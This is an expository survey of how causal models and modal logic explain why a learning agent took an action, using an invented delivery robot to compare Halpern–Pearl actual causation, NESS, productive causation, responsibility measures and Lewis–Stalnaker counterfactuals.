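# Explaining why a learning agent acted as it did: causal models and modal logic

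## Learning agents, why-questions and causal models

A learning agent is a system that observes a situation, chooses actions that affect what happens next, and has learned how to choose through training. Game-playing programs, delivery robots and assistants built on large language models can all be learning agents. When one of them does something surprising, people ask why it did that and not something else. Its designers often cannot say. They chose the training method and the goal, but the rule that produced the action is usually a neural network, and nobody can work out the reasons by reading its numerical parameters.

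Two formal traditions offer ways to explain why a learning agent acted as it did. In one, researchers write the agent and its surroundings as causal equations and work out what would have changed the action. In the other, they use modal logic, the logic of necessity, knowledge and "if it had been". Much of the applied work is called explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain: the agent's overall behavior, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action in a given situation. Single actions are the main concern here.

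### Agents, policies and Markov decision processes

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that determines how it acts in each state. A policy is deterministic if it gives one action per state, and stochastic if it gives each action a probability.

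The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities, which give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … has the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

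An imaginary delivery robot stands at a street corner. The state records where the robot is and whether something blocks the pavement ahead. The robot can go straight on or make a detour. Its only reward is 1 on delivery, which takes 15 steps by the direct route and 17 by the detour. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that when γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 after 15 steps (0.99¹⁵) and 0.84 after 17, so going straight on is better if the pavement is clear. If the pavement is blocked, going straight on succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot stuck for good, so it is worth 0.86p. The detour is then better whenever p is below about 0.98, so a robot that learned this task well would detour around almost any obstacle.

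By that calculation, the robot detoured because the detour had the higher expected return. This explanation is thin because it describes the task, and it applies to the robot only if training succeeded. A badly trained robot might turn off at every shadow, and if a shadow happened to fall on a real obstacle, the calculation would seem to explain the turn. A real robot also cannot observe the state of the street directly. Murphy describes the more general case, a partially observable process, in which the agent keeps an internal state, updates it with each new observation and uses it to choose actions. Many different streets can produce the same camera image, so an explanation has to represent the obstacle separately from the camera's reading of it.

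### Fact, foil and three different questions

In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) describes a self-driving car that is about to change lanes when another vehicle cuts in from the left. The car brakes hard and stops. It could have slowed down smoothly, or kept its speed, expecting the other driver to yield. Someone who asks why the car braked usually has one of these alternatives in mind, and the right answer depends on which one.

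The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) illustrates these terms with Elizabeth, who opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed. It fails if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that just as well. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, a good answer must cite a cause of the fact, and that cause must have no counterpart in the history of the foil's not happening.

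We can answer "why P rather than Q?" without fully explaining both P and the absence of Q. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, illustrates this with a toy program that classifies insects and spiders by their features. Suppose we know only that the animal in the picture has four wings. We cannot list everything that made the program output "bee", since we know nothing about the legs, eyes or stinger, but we can say that it output "bee" rather than "fly" because flies have two wings. The example is a reply to some philosophers who have doubted that the foil, Q, adds anything. They take the question to mean "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a compound event. The example does not show that every why-question has a foil. The 2017 survey also reports the view that answering some why-questions requires an unbroken causal chain leading up to the event, which an engineer tracing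 a fault may want.

Miller distinguishes two kinds of contrast. "Why did the robot detour rather than go straight on?" compares what the robot did with something it did not do in the same situation. "Why did the robot detour today, but go straight on yesterday?" compares two things that both happened, perhaps under different versions of the software. For agents built on language models, the alternatives include calls to software tools, and a run is a long series of states, actions and observations. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) ask why such an agent took a particular action at that point rather than the alternatives available in its current state. They argue that a score for how much each input mattered helps only if one also knows which actions the agent could take and what its memory and earlier observations contained.

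People who ask why an agent acted may also want to know why an outcome occurred and who is to blame for it. If the robot takes a detour and a meal arrives cold, they can ask why the robot chose the detour, why the meal was cold, and who is at fault. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) also distinguishes the reasons for choosing an action from the action's effect on the outcome. The meal may have been cold because the restaurant packed it badly, which would not explain why the robot chose the detour.

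In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern note that a voter bears less responsibility for an 11–0 result than for a 6–5 one, although causality is usually treated as all or nothing. They define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent considered possible, so two people can cause the same harm in the same way and deserve different blame. People's judgments of causal responsibility also depend on the kind of agent. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants considered pairs of agents that both intended a harmful outcome. When one agent was human, participants assigned more causal responsibility to the human, even if the human was further back in the chain of events. When both were parts of one AI system, they assigned more to the part nearer the outcome. The subject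 from here on is why an agent chose its action, and an explanation of that choice should not vary in this way with who else was involved.

### Causal models

A causal model describes a situation with a set of variables and specifies how some of them determine others. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, set out the version that most of this literature uses. Some variables are exogenous, which means that nothing in the model determines their values. Each of the others, called endogenous variables, has one structural equation that gives its value from the values of other variables. If the equation for X is X = U + Y, then U = 2 and Y = 3 give X = 5. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. As long as no variable depends on itself through a loop, the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables, which can be found by working through the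 equations.

Structural equations, unlike equations in algebra, have a direction, which we can see when we intervene. To intervene on X is to replace its equation with a constant and leave the context and every other equation unchanged. If we set X to 7 in the example, Y is still 3. Halpern and Pass write [X ← x]φ for the claim that φ would hold if X were set to x. We can also replace an equation with a different rule, as Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) do in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* when they swap one policy for another. In their models, the decision-maker determines the equation for the action, while nature determines the equations for its consequences.

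The delivery robot can now have a causal model. It too is invented, and deliberately small. The robot carries a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and its software consults the lidar only when the camera is silent. One outside variable, U, has the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 and stands for whatever in the street sets off the two sensors. The equations are:

- C = the first digit of U (1 if the camera sees an obstacle)
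- L = the second digit of U (1 if the lidar sees one)
- CA = C (the camera alarm)
- LA = 1 if L = 1 and CA = 0; otherwise LA = 0 (the lidar alarm)
- D = 1 if CA = 1 or LA = 1; otherwise D = 0 (the robot detours)

The equation for D stands for what the robot learned. C and L have equations of their own, trivial as these are, because the definition of causation that Halpern and Pass start from allows only inside variables to be causes. Working through the four contexts gives:

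| Context | C | L | CA | LA | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In context 11, both sensors detect the obstacle. Suppose we intervene to set C to 0, as if someone had taped over the lens. U stays at 11 because the tape does not move the obstacle, so L is still 1. But CA becomes 0, so the lidar now determines whether the robot detours. LA and D are both 1, and the robot still detours. In context 10, the same intervention gives D = 0, and the robot drives straight on.

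In context 11, the camera's alarm set off the detour, but the robot would have taken the same detour without it. This makes it awkward to say that the camera made the robot turn. Halpern and Pass use equations of the same form for a standard puzzle in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. Halpern and Pearl designed their definition of an actual cause with such cases in mind.

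### Chance, and what would have happened this time

The robot's equations are deterministic, whereas a Markov decision process can have random transitions. As Murphy notes, one can write a random transition as a fixed function with random noise among its inputs. The noise becomes an outside variable, and the causal model gains a probability distribution over contexts.

The reverse step loses information. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with a toy model of a store that is either full or empty each day. A manager decides whether to order goods, and hidden handling errors, which happen on nine days out of ten, affect both the order and the next day's stock. When the store is empty and the manager chooses to order nothing, the store is full the next day with probability 0.1. If the manager of an empty store is instead forced to order nothing, the probability is 0.82. The probabilities differ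 because, under the store's equations, a manager with an empty store chooses to order nothing only on a day without an error, so observing that choice gives information about errors that forcing it does not.

We can't answer a question about one particular day from either figure. Suppose the store was empty, the manager ordered nothing, and the store was still empty the next morning. The equations then imply that there was no error and no unusual demand that day, and with those values held fixed, an order would certainly have filled the store. In general, forcing an order when the store is empty fills it with probability only 0.18. "Why did the agent do that?" is a question about a particular occasion, so a table of transition probabilities and rewards is not enough to answer it.

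### Possible worlds, "necessarily" and "knows"

Modal logic starts from possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. In the robot's model, the four contexts can serve as worlds because each determines the value of every variable. A modal operator makes the truth of a statement depend on what holds across several worlds.

The formula □φ, read "box φ", means "necessarily φ" and is true when φ holds in every world under consideration. For causal necessity, these worlds are all the situations compatible with the causal rules, which here are the four rows of the table. So □(if CA = 1, then D = 1) is true, but □(D = 1) is false because the robot goes straight on in context 00.

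"Knows" works the same way over a smaller set of worlds. Halpern and Pass represent a person's epistemic state as the set of contexts she considers possible, and she knows whatever is true in all of them. Take a passer-by who understands the robot's equations and sees it turn off its course, but cannot see its sensor readings. She can rule out 00, which leaves 01, 10 and 11. She knows that at least one sensor detected an obstacle, but not that the camera did. If a lamp on the robot then shows that the camera alarm is on, only 10 and 11 remain, so she knows that C = 1. She still cannot tell whether tape over the lens would have kept the robot on its course, because it would have in context 10 but not in 11.

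One can also interpret "if it had been" statements in the tradition of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, by looking at the closest possible worlds in which the "if" part is true.

### What the equations are about

These definitions don't restrict what the variables can stand for. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) model the environment, particularly how the agent's actions influence it. In Miller's animal classifier, the equations describe the decision procedure, from the number of wings to the output label. Montese explains the braking car by the intentions that an observer can attribute to it, saying that it stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions. An intention here is the probability, estimated from the car's observed behaviour, that it will reach a certain kind of state and act in a certain way there.

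These accounts can conflict over the same action, and each can be right about its own subject yet miss what produced the action. A perfect model of the traffic may leave out the network that applied the brake, and an intention attributed to the car may fit everything it has done but correspond to nothing in its software. Before accepting a causal explanation of an agent's action, one therefore has to ask whether its equations describe the environment, the decision procedure, or the agent's beliefs and goals.

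## Actual cause: which fact made the agent act

The usual test of causation in law is the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. In a causal model, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ if X = x and φ both hold in the given context and [X ← x′] makes φ false for some other value x′. When only the delivery robot's camera detects the obstacle (context 10), C = 1 is a but-for cause of the detour, D = 1.

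When both sensors detect the obstacle (context 11), neither detection passes the test. As we saw, D stays at 1 if we set C to 0. It also stays at 1 if we set L to 0, because the camera alarm is still on. Setting both C and L to 0 does give D = 0, so the two detections pass the test together. But testing them together treats the two sensors alike, even though the software never checked the lidar.

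### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again, and most recent work uses this modified version. Let X stand for one or more variables inside the model. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in a given context if it meets three conditions:

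- AC1: X = x and φ both hold in that context.
- AC2: There are alternative values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] makes φ false.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

W is the witness set. If it is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test, so every single fact that passes that test is also an actual cause. Otherwise we ask what would have happened if X had been different while certain other things stayed as they really were. For the robot in context 11, the relevant interventions are these:

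| Change | Held at its actual value | CA | LA | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C ← 0 | nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C ← 0 | LA = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L ← 0 | nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L ← 0 | LA = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C ← 0 and L ← 0 | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we hold the lidar alarm off, as it actually was, and set C to 0, the robot drives straight on, so C = 1 is an actual cause of the detour. The same witness shows that the camera alarm, CA = 1, is also a cause. L = 1 is not a cause, because changing L has no effect on the camera or its alarm, so D stays at 1 whatever we hold fixed. The last row doesn't make L = 1 part of a cause either, because the pair C = 1 and L = 1 satisfies AC2 but fails AC3, since C = 1 satisfies AC2 on its own.

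Philosophers call this structure preemption. In David Lewis's rock-throwing puzzle, Suzy's throw corresponds to C, Billy's to L, and their rocks' hits to CA and LA.

Halpern and Pass concede that fixing some variables at their actual values looks ad hoc at first. They defend it with the example of a loan decision that gender affects in two ways, through salary and through the lender's view of how reliable men and women are. To find how much gender mattered through salary alone, one can hold perceived reliability fixed and change gender. Similarly, holding LA fixed isolates the camera's effect through its own alarm. They describe a cause as a but-for cause conditional on some further truth, a definition that can also be used in other logics of counterfactuals.

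### Earlier versions and joint causes

The original and updated definitions let the witness variables take values they did not actually have. We can show that the camera caused the detour by supposing that the lidar saw nothing (L = 0), since the detour then depends on C. But if we suppose instead that the camera saw nothing, the detour depends on L, so these definitions need an extra condition to rule out the lidar. With the supposed cause at its actual value and the witness variables at their imagined values, the outcome must still occur even if we restore any of the remaining variables to their actual values. The lidar fails this condition because, with C = 0 and L = 1, restoring LA to 0 gives D = 0.

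Hopkins and Pearl found a case in which the original condition was too weak. One man loads a second man's gun, but the second man does not fire. A third man loads and fires his own gun, killing a prisoner. Under the original definition, the first man's loading was a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if the second man had fired and the third had not. The 2005 update requires the outcome to still occur even when only some of the witness variables take their imagined values. If only the third man's action changes, nobody fires and the prisoner lives, so the first man's loading no longer counts as a cause.

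The updated version still gives odd results. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. B's voters are not causes of A's victory. If we add a third candidate who receives no votes, B's voters become causes, because we can now imagine eight of A's supporters voting for the newcomer instead. The modified definition avoids this because it does not allow imagined votes as witnesses. It is also the strictest of the three definitions. Halpern proves that any fact that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the other two.

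The versions also disagree about overdetermination, where two independent facts are each enough for the outcome. For example, a second robot might read both sensors at once and detour if either detects something, so that D = 1 if C = 1 or L = 1. When both sensors detect something, each detection is a cause under the older definitions. Under the modified definition, the two detections together are the cause and each is only part of it, because we can't make the detour depend on one sensor alone by holding actual facts fixed.

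The second robot detours in the same contexts as the first, so nobody could tell them apart by putting obstacles in front of them and recording which way they went. But the camera alone caused the first robot's detour, while both sensors together caused the second's. Finding the actual cause of a learning agent's action therefore requires knowing or assuming something about how the agent computes its decisions, beyond which action it takes for each input.

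### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern build their measure of responsibility on the original definition. The degree of responsibility of X = x for φ is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change for φ to depend on X in the but-for sense. If X = x is not a cause of φ, the degree is 0.

In an 11–0 election, one voter could change the result only if five others had already switched sides, making the count 6–5. So k = 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 1001–0 election, each voter's degree would be 1/501. In a 6–5 election, each voter on the winning side could have reversed the result alone, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. Under the modified definition, no single voter in the 11–0 election is a cause of the result, but any six of them together are.

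For the robot that reads both sensors at once, each detection has degree 1/2, because we must change the other detection first. For the robot with the alarms, the camera's detection has degree 1, because we need only hold LA at its actual value, which changes nothing. The lidar's degree is 0. The measure reflects how much backup the outcome had, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to assess fault tolerance, since a component with degree 1 is a single point of failure. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively.

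### Sufficient sets, switches and production

A rival approach asks which facts were sufficient for the outcome. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). Sander Beckers formalises this idea in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020). A fact directly NESS-causes an outcome if it belongs to a set of actual facts that guarantees the outcome through the outcome's own equation, and the set without that fact would not guarantee it. A fact is also a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes links it to the outcome. In context 11, C = 1 guarantees CA = 1, which guarantees D = 1, so the camera's detection is a NESS cause of the detour. L = 1 could contribute only by turning on the lidar alarm, which stayed off, so it is not a NESS cause.

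This handles preemption well but has trouble with switches. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a switch that sends current through one of two circuits, either of which lights the same lamp. Intuitively, the switch's position did not cause the lamp to light, because the lamp would have lit either way. But the position belongs to a chain of sufficient sets, so it is a NESS cause. It is also a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, because if we hold the idle circuit at its actual value, off, and flip the switch, the lamp goes out. An agent could have the same structure if its operator chose between two navigation programs that would both have ordered the detour.

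Beckers and Joost Vennekens tried to exclude switches by requiring that the alternative value would not have been a NESS cause of the outcome. This works for the lamp, but it also excludes the robot's camera, because if the camera had detected nothing, that would have led to the detour through the lidar alarm. Beckers's later definition, counterfactual NESS, compares the two values only along the same path. C = 0 cannot produce a detour through the camera alarm, so C = 1 is a cause again, and the switch is too, for the same reason.

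Lee and Bareinboim's own definition is meant to get both cases right. It lets the witness variables take any values, as the original Halpern–Pearl definition does, but only variables that would keep their actual values if X were set to x′ can be witnesses. X = x is then a cause of Y = y if, for some x′ and some witness, it meets three conditions:

- Dependence: setting X to x′ and the witness to its chosen values changes Y, and no smaller part of this combined intervention could change Y.
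- Production: there is a path of arrows from X to Y, outside the witness, on which every intermediate variable changes its value and is itself a cause of Y = y under this same definition.
- Asymmetry: in the model where X has been set to x′, X = x′ does not meet the conditions of dependence and production for Y = y.

Flipping the lamp's switch changes both circuits, so neither can serve as a witness. The lamp stays lit, so dependence fails. For the robot in context 11, LA cannot be the witness because it would change if C were 0, but L can. The robot drives on if C and L are both set to 0, but not if only one of them is. The path runs through CA, which changes from 1 to 0 and passes the same test. Asymmetry also holds, because in the model with C = 0, switching the camera's detection back on guarantees a detour whatever the lidar does. So C = 1 is a cause. L = 1 fails the production condition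 because its path runs through LA, which is 0 both in fact and under the intervention.

The definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | Preempting cause (the camera) | Switch | Each of two independent, sufficient facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | cause | cause | only part of a cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens | not a cause | not a cause | cause |
| Counterfactual NESS | cause | cause | cause |
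| Productive actual causation | cause | not a cause | cause |

The last row matches Lee and Bareinboim's intuitions throughout, but its verdict on the camera depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose we drop the variable L and make the lidar alarm's equation depend directly on the second digit of U. The robot behaves exactly as before, but every variable between C and D now changes when C does, so no witness is available and C = 1 is no longer a cause. Lee and Bareinboim accept this kind of result. They argue that a preempting cause whose backup simply stays inactive has the same equations as a switch, so any definition that rejects switches must also reject it, unless the model contains more detail. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the camera remains a cause in the smaller model because LA can still be held fixed.

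Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, argues that intuitions about examples cannot by themselves produce a consensus on such questions. He returns to the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, combines six formal notions of sufficiency with two of necessity, and recommends one of the twelve resulting definitions. Rival theories may also differ less than their labels suggest. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther presented their account as an alternative to counterfactual theories, but Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, proves that a counterfactual definition gives the same verdict in every model of their framework. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that no universal definition of actual causality has been found and that some authors now argue for having several.

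### Which variables, and what is normal

All these verdicts depend on the model. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, points out that smoking cannot be a cause of someone's lung cancer in a model that has no variable for smoking. Similarly, nothing about the robot's training can be a cause of its detour in the model used here, because the model represents training only through the equation for D, not as a variable. Halpern considers this dependence an advantage because two people who disagree about a cause can argue about which model better describes the situation, as lawyers already do.

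That is a good reply when the facts can show which model is right. The software either reads the lidar only when the camera reports nothing or reads both sensors at once, and an engineer can find out which. The reply is less helpful when both models are accurate. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a railway switch and a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, so the train arrives either way. If one variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch did not cause the arrival. If each track has its own variable, flipping the switch did cause it, because we can hold fixed the fact that the train was not on the left-hand track.

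Which fact counts as the cause also depends on how the outcome is described. Lee and Bareinboim imagine two clients sending files to a server. If the server keeps only the first file it receives, the first client is the but-for cause of which file is stored. If later files overwrite earlier ones, the second client is. If the question is only why the server has a file, either client would have been enough. Lee and Bareinboim argue that the foil of the why-question should determine how finely to describe the outcome. Someone who asks why the robot detoured rather than went straight does not care which alarm ordered the turn, so D needs only two values.

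A common way to deal with the remaining bad verdicts is to consider what is normal. Halpern (2008) introduces this in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* to repair what he calls a serious defect in the definition. Later versions rank situations by how normal they are and count a witness only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. A situation in which the switch points left but the train is not on the left-hand track is less normal than what happened, so flipping the switch no longer counts as a cause.

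In another case, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there and will make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. Under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions, the antidote is a cause of the survival, because if we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies. But the assassin in the story would not poison coffee that had no antidote, so Halpern excludes that situation as abnormal.

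But the robot's witness is abnormal in much the same way. To show that the camera caused the detour, the modified definition needs a situation in which the camera is silent, the lidar sees the obstacle and the lidar alarm stays off. Under the robot's equations, this never happens unless someone interferes. If we exclude it, C = 1 is no longer a cause by itself. The cause becomes the pair C = 1 and L = 1, because a street in which neither sensor sees anything is normal, and the lidar is then as much a part of the cause as the camera. Chockler and Halpern noticed the same problem with the rock-throwers. If we exclude situations in which Billy's accurate throw misses, Suzy's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2. Using normality here requires an independent reason to treat a failed alarm as a smaller departure from the normal than an assassin who acts against his own plan.

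In his 2026 paper, Beckers finds a related difficulty in the work of Andreas and Günther, who proposed seven definitions between 2020 and 2025. In some of their papers, they distinguish switches from preemption by the structure of the equations. In later ones, they do so by which events are "deviant", meaning that they depart from a default. Beckers argues that the later approach gets preemption wrong whenever the backup is not deviant. A lidar working normally would plausibly be such a backup.

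### The cost of finding causes

The robot has few enough variables to check by hand. In general, any subset of the other variables could be the witness set, so 20 candidate variables give about a million sets to try. Halpern shows that deciding whether a single fact is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. A proposed witness is therefore quick to check, but no method finds one quickly in every case unless P = NP. If the candidate cause consists of several facts, one must also show that no smaller set of them would do. The combined problem is complete for a class called D₁ᴾ.

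Identifying causes is computationally harder under the older definitions. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, report that under the original definition the problem is NP-complete if every variable has two values, and otherwise Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which is one level higher in the standard hierarchy of hard problems. They prove that the updated definition makes the problem D₂ᴾ-complete. It again combines the search for a witness with a check for smaller causes, but each is now one level harder. The modified definition's lower complexity is one reason *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts it.

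Degrees of responsibility and blame may require a list of all the causes, and until recently no procedure was guaranteed to produce one. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) provides such a procedure for the modified definition. The algorithm starts by assuming that the outcome did not happen and works backward through the equations, collecting the combinations of values compatible with that assumption. To test a candidate cause and witness set, it checks whether any of these combinations contains the actual context and the actual values of the witness, so it does not have to try the alternative values one by one. The number of candidates can still grow exponentially, and on random models with two-valued variables the method was practical for up to 15 variables.

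Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm is faster on sparse models. If each variable has at most three direct causes, it typically takes less than a second to check a cause in a model with 20 variables, while their checkers for the older definitions exceed a ten-second limit on models with more than about 12. The advantage shrinks as variables have more direct causes. A unit in a neural network often has hundreds of them, so these methods suit a model with a few meaningful variables, such as the robot's alarms, much better than the network.

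### Averaging instead of searching

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) avoids the exhaustive search. The Halpern–Pearl definition requires that at least one witness set reveal a dependence. The paper instead measures probabilistic causal impact, which is the probability that a witness set drawn from a given distribution reveals one. This probability is an average over witness sets, so one can estimate it by random sampling.

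The main example is an invented bank that checks only men's credit and rejects everyone else. Alice, a woman with bad credit, is refused a loan. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, because as a man she would have failed the credit check, and as a woman with good credit she would still have been rejected. Under the modified definition her gender is the cause, because if we hold fixed that she did not fail a check, she would have got the loan as a man.

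In a probabilistic version of the example, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and it makes occasional exceptions. Pearl's probability of necessity, which has no witness sets, now wrongly ranks Alice's credit above her gender, while probabilistic causal impact ranks gender first. If Alice had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit with probability 0.9 and overlooked the bad result with probability 0.05, so Pearl's measure gives her gender a score of 0.045. If her credit had been good, the bank would have checked it with probability 0.2 and then accepted her with probability 0.9, so her credit gets 0.18.

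To compute the score, an analyst chooses which variables are suspects and which can be witnesses, and sets probabilities for selecting them and for the suspects' alternative values. The program repeatedly draws some suspects and witnesses and simulates two situations. The suspects take alternative values in the first and keep their actual values in the second, while the witnesses keep their actual values in both. A suspect's score rises if the outcome changes in the first situation and falls if it changes in the second.

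A simplified version for the robot uses only the first situation. Let the suspects be C and L, drawn singly or together with equal probability, and let LA be held fixed half the time. If we change C alone, the robot drives on only when LA is held. If we change L alone, it never drives on, and if we change both, it always does. So the robot drives on in three quarters of the draws that include C and in half of those that include L. The camera scores higher, but the lidar still gets a substantial score from the draws in which the camera changed too. If we draw only one suspect at a time, the camera scores 1/2 and the lidar 0. Urbaniak and colleagues recommend checking whether the ranking stays the same as one allows larger sets of suspects.

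In their experiments, the scores agreed with actual causality in all ten checks on a synthetic model that included preemption and overdetermination. Exact search timed out at 17 variables. With an hour of computing on inexpensive hardware, the sampling method could handle somewhere between 73 and 145 variables, and with 89 variables it identified the right cause 85% of the time. In an epidemic model, it assigned a lockdown about twice as much responsibility as masks, whereas the but-for test could not distinguish them. They also applied it to a deployed system for valuing property. SHAP, a widely used method for scoring the inputs of a prediction, concentrated its scores on a few variables close to the final estimate, while their method spread responsibility over earlier causes. This comparison does not establish which method is right.

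Urbaniak and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a suspect's score is positive exactly when it is an actual cause. Sampling can still miss a witness set that rarely comes up, and in the worst case finding it takes as long as searching all the witness sets. The method also requires a probabilistic causal model from which it can sample what would have happened. Someone has to build that model or learn it from data before applying any of these definitions to a learning agent.

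## Counterfactual conditionals: conditional logic and causal equations compared

The but-for test and the Halpern–Pearl definition both depend on statements about what would have happened if something had been different. In a causal model, we evaluate such a statement by intervening. Philosophers have an older method, which Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 and David Lewis developed in *Counterfactuals* (1973). It uses possible worlds, ordered by how close they are to the actual one, instead of equations.

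### Closest worlds

In propositional logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so every conditional about something that did not happen would be trivially true. Requiring B to hold in every world where A holds is too strict, because "if this match had been struck, it would have lit" can be true even though the match would not have lit if it had been struck while wet. *Alternatives in counterfactuals* (Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg) uses a similar pair of sentences to illustrate Stalnaker's idea, which is to check whether B holds in a world where A is true and as little else as possible differs from ours. If the match is in fact dry, it is also dry in the closest worlds where someone strikes it, so wet worlds matter only when the antecedent (the "if" part) mentions them.

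Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, gives each world w its own ordering of worlds, in which u ≤ v means that u is at least as close to w as v is. The ordering is reflexive and transitive, and w is strictly closer to itself than any other world is. An A-world is a world where A holds, and it is among the closest if no other A-world is strictly closer to w. The conditional A □→ B is true at w if B holds in all the closest A-worlds. The arrow has a box because the conditional expresses a kind of necessity, limited to those worlds.

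Lewis allows several worlds to tie for closest, while Stalnaker assumes a single closest world for each antecedent. Suppose both of the delivery robot's sensors detect an obstacle (context 11), and we measure closeness by how many sensor readings differ. Contexts 10 and 01, in which exactly one sensor detects the obstacle, are then equally close. For Lewis, it is true that if exactly one sensor had detected the obstacle, it would have been the camera or the lidar, but false that it would have been the camera and false that it would have been the lidar. For Stalnaker, one of the last two statements must be true. In general, Stalnaker accepts the inference from "A □→ (B or C)" to "(A □→ B) or (A □→ C)", and Lewis rejects it.

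### From dependence to causation and explanation

In "Causation" (1973), Lewis used these conditionals to define causes. One event depends causally on another, separate event if both occurred and the first would not have occurred without the second. This is the but-for test, evaluated using closest worlds instead of interventions. An event is a cause of another if a chain of such dependences links them. Lewis used chains because he wanted A to be a cause of C whenever A causes B and B causes C, which dependence alone does not guarantee.

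Chains of dependence handle some cases of preemption. In context 11, the detour does not depend on the camera's detection, because the lidar would have taken over. But suppose the camera alarm works by issuing a separate turning command, T, so that T = CA, and the robot detours if T = 1 or LA = 1. If the command had failed, the camera alarm would still have kept the lidar alarm off, so the robot would have gone straight on. The detour therefore depends on the command, the command on the camera alarm, and the camera alarm on the detection, which makes the detection a cause. Without T there is no such chain, because switching off the camera alarm switches on the lidar alarm. The case of Suzy and Billy's rocks also lacks such a chain, and Lewis discussed it in a 2000 paper that replaced his original theory. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts the detection as a cause with or without T, since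 it allows the lidar alarm to be held off.

In "Causal Explanation" (1986), Lewis argued that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. On this view, "the camera saw an obstacle" and "training penalised getting stuck" could both explain the detour, and the better answer depends on what the listener wants to know. Lewis's causal history includes every event that led to the detour, whereas a causal model includes only the variables its designer put in.

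### Interventions and closest worlds

Stalnaker's and Lewis's definitions do not specify what makes one world closer than another. In 1979, Lewis proposed that the closest worlds usually share our history until shortly before the supposed event, when a "small miracle", a local violation of our laws, brings the event about. An intervention similarly overrides one equation and keeps the background conditions.

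*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives a numerical example with the equations X = U₁, Y = X + U₂ and Z = X + Y + U₃, where we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. To find what Z would have been if Y had been 3, we first infer the outside variables from the observations: U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1. We then replace the equation for Y with Y = 3 and solve again. X is still 1, and Z is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Pearl calls these three steps abduction, action and prediction. He regarded interventions as a precise substitute for Lewis's miracles.

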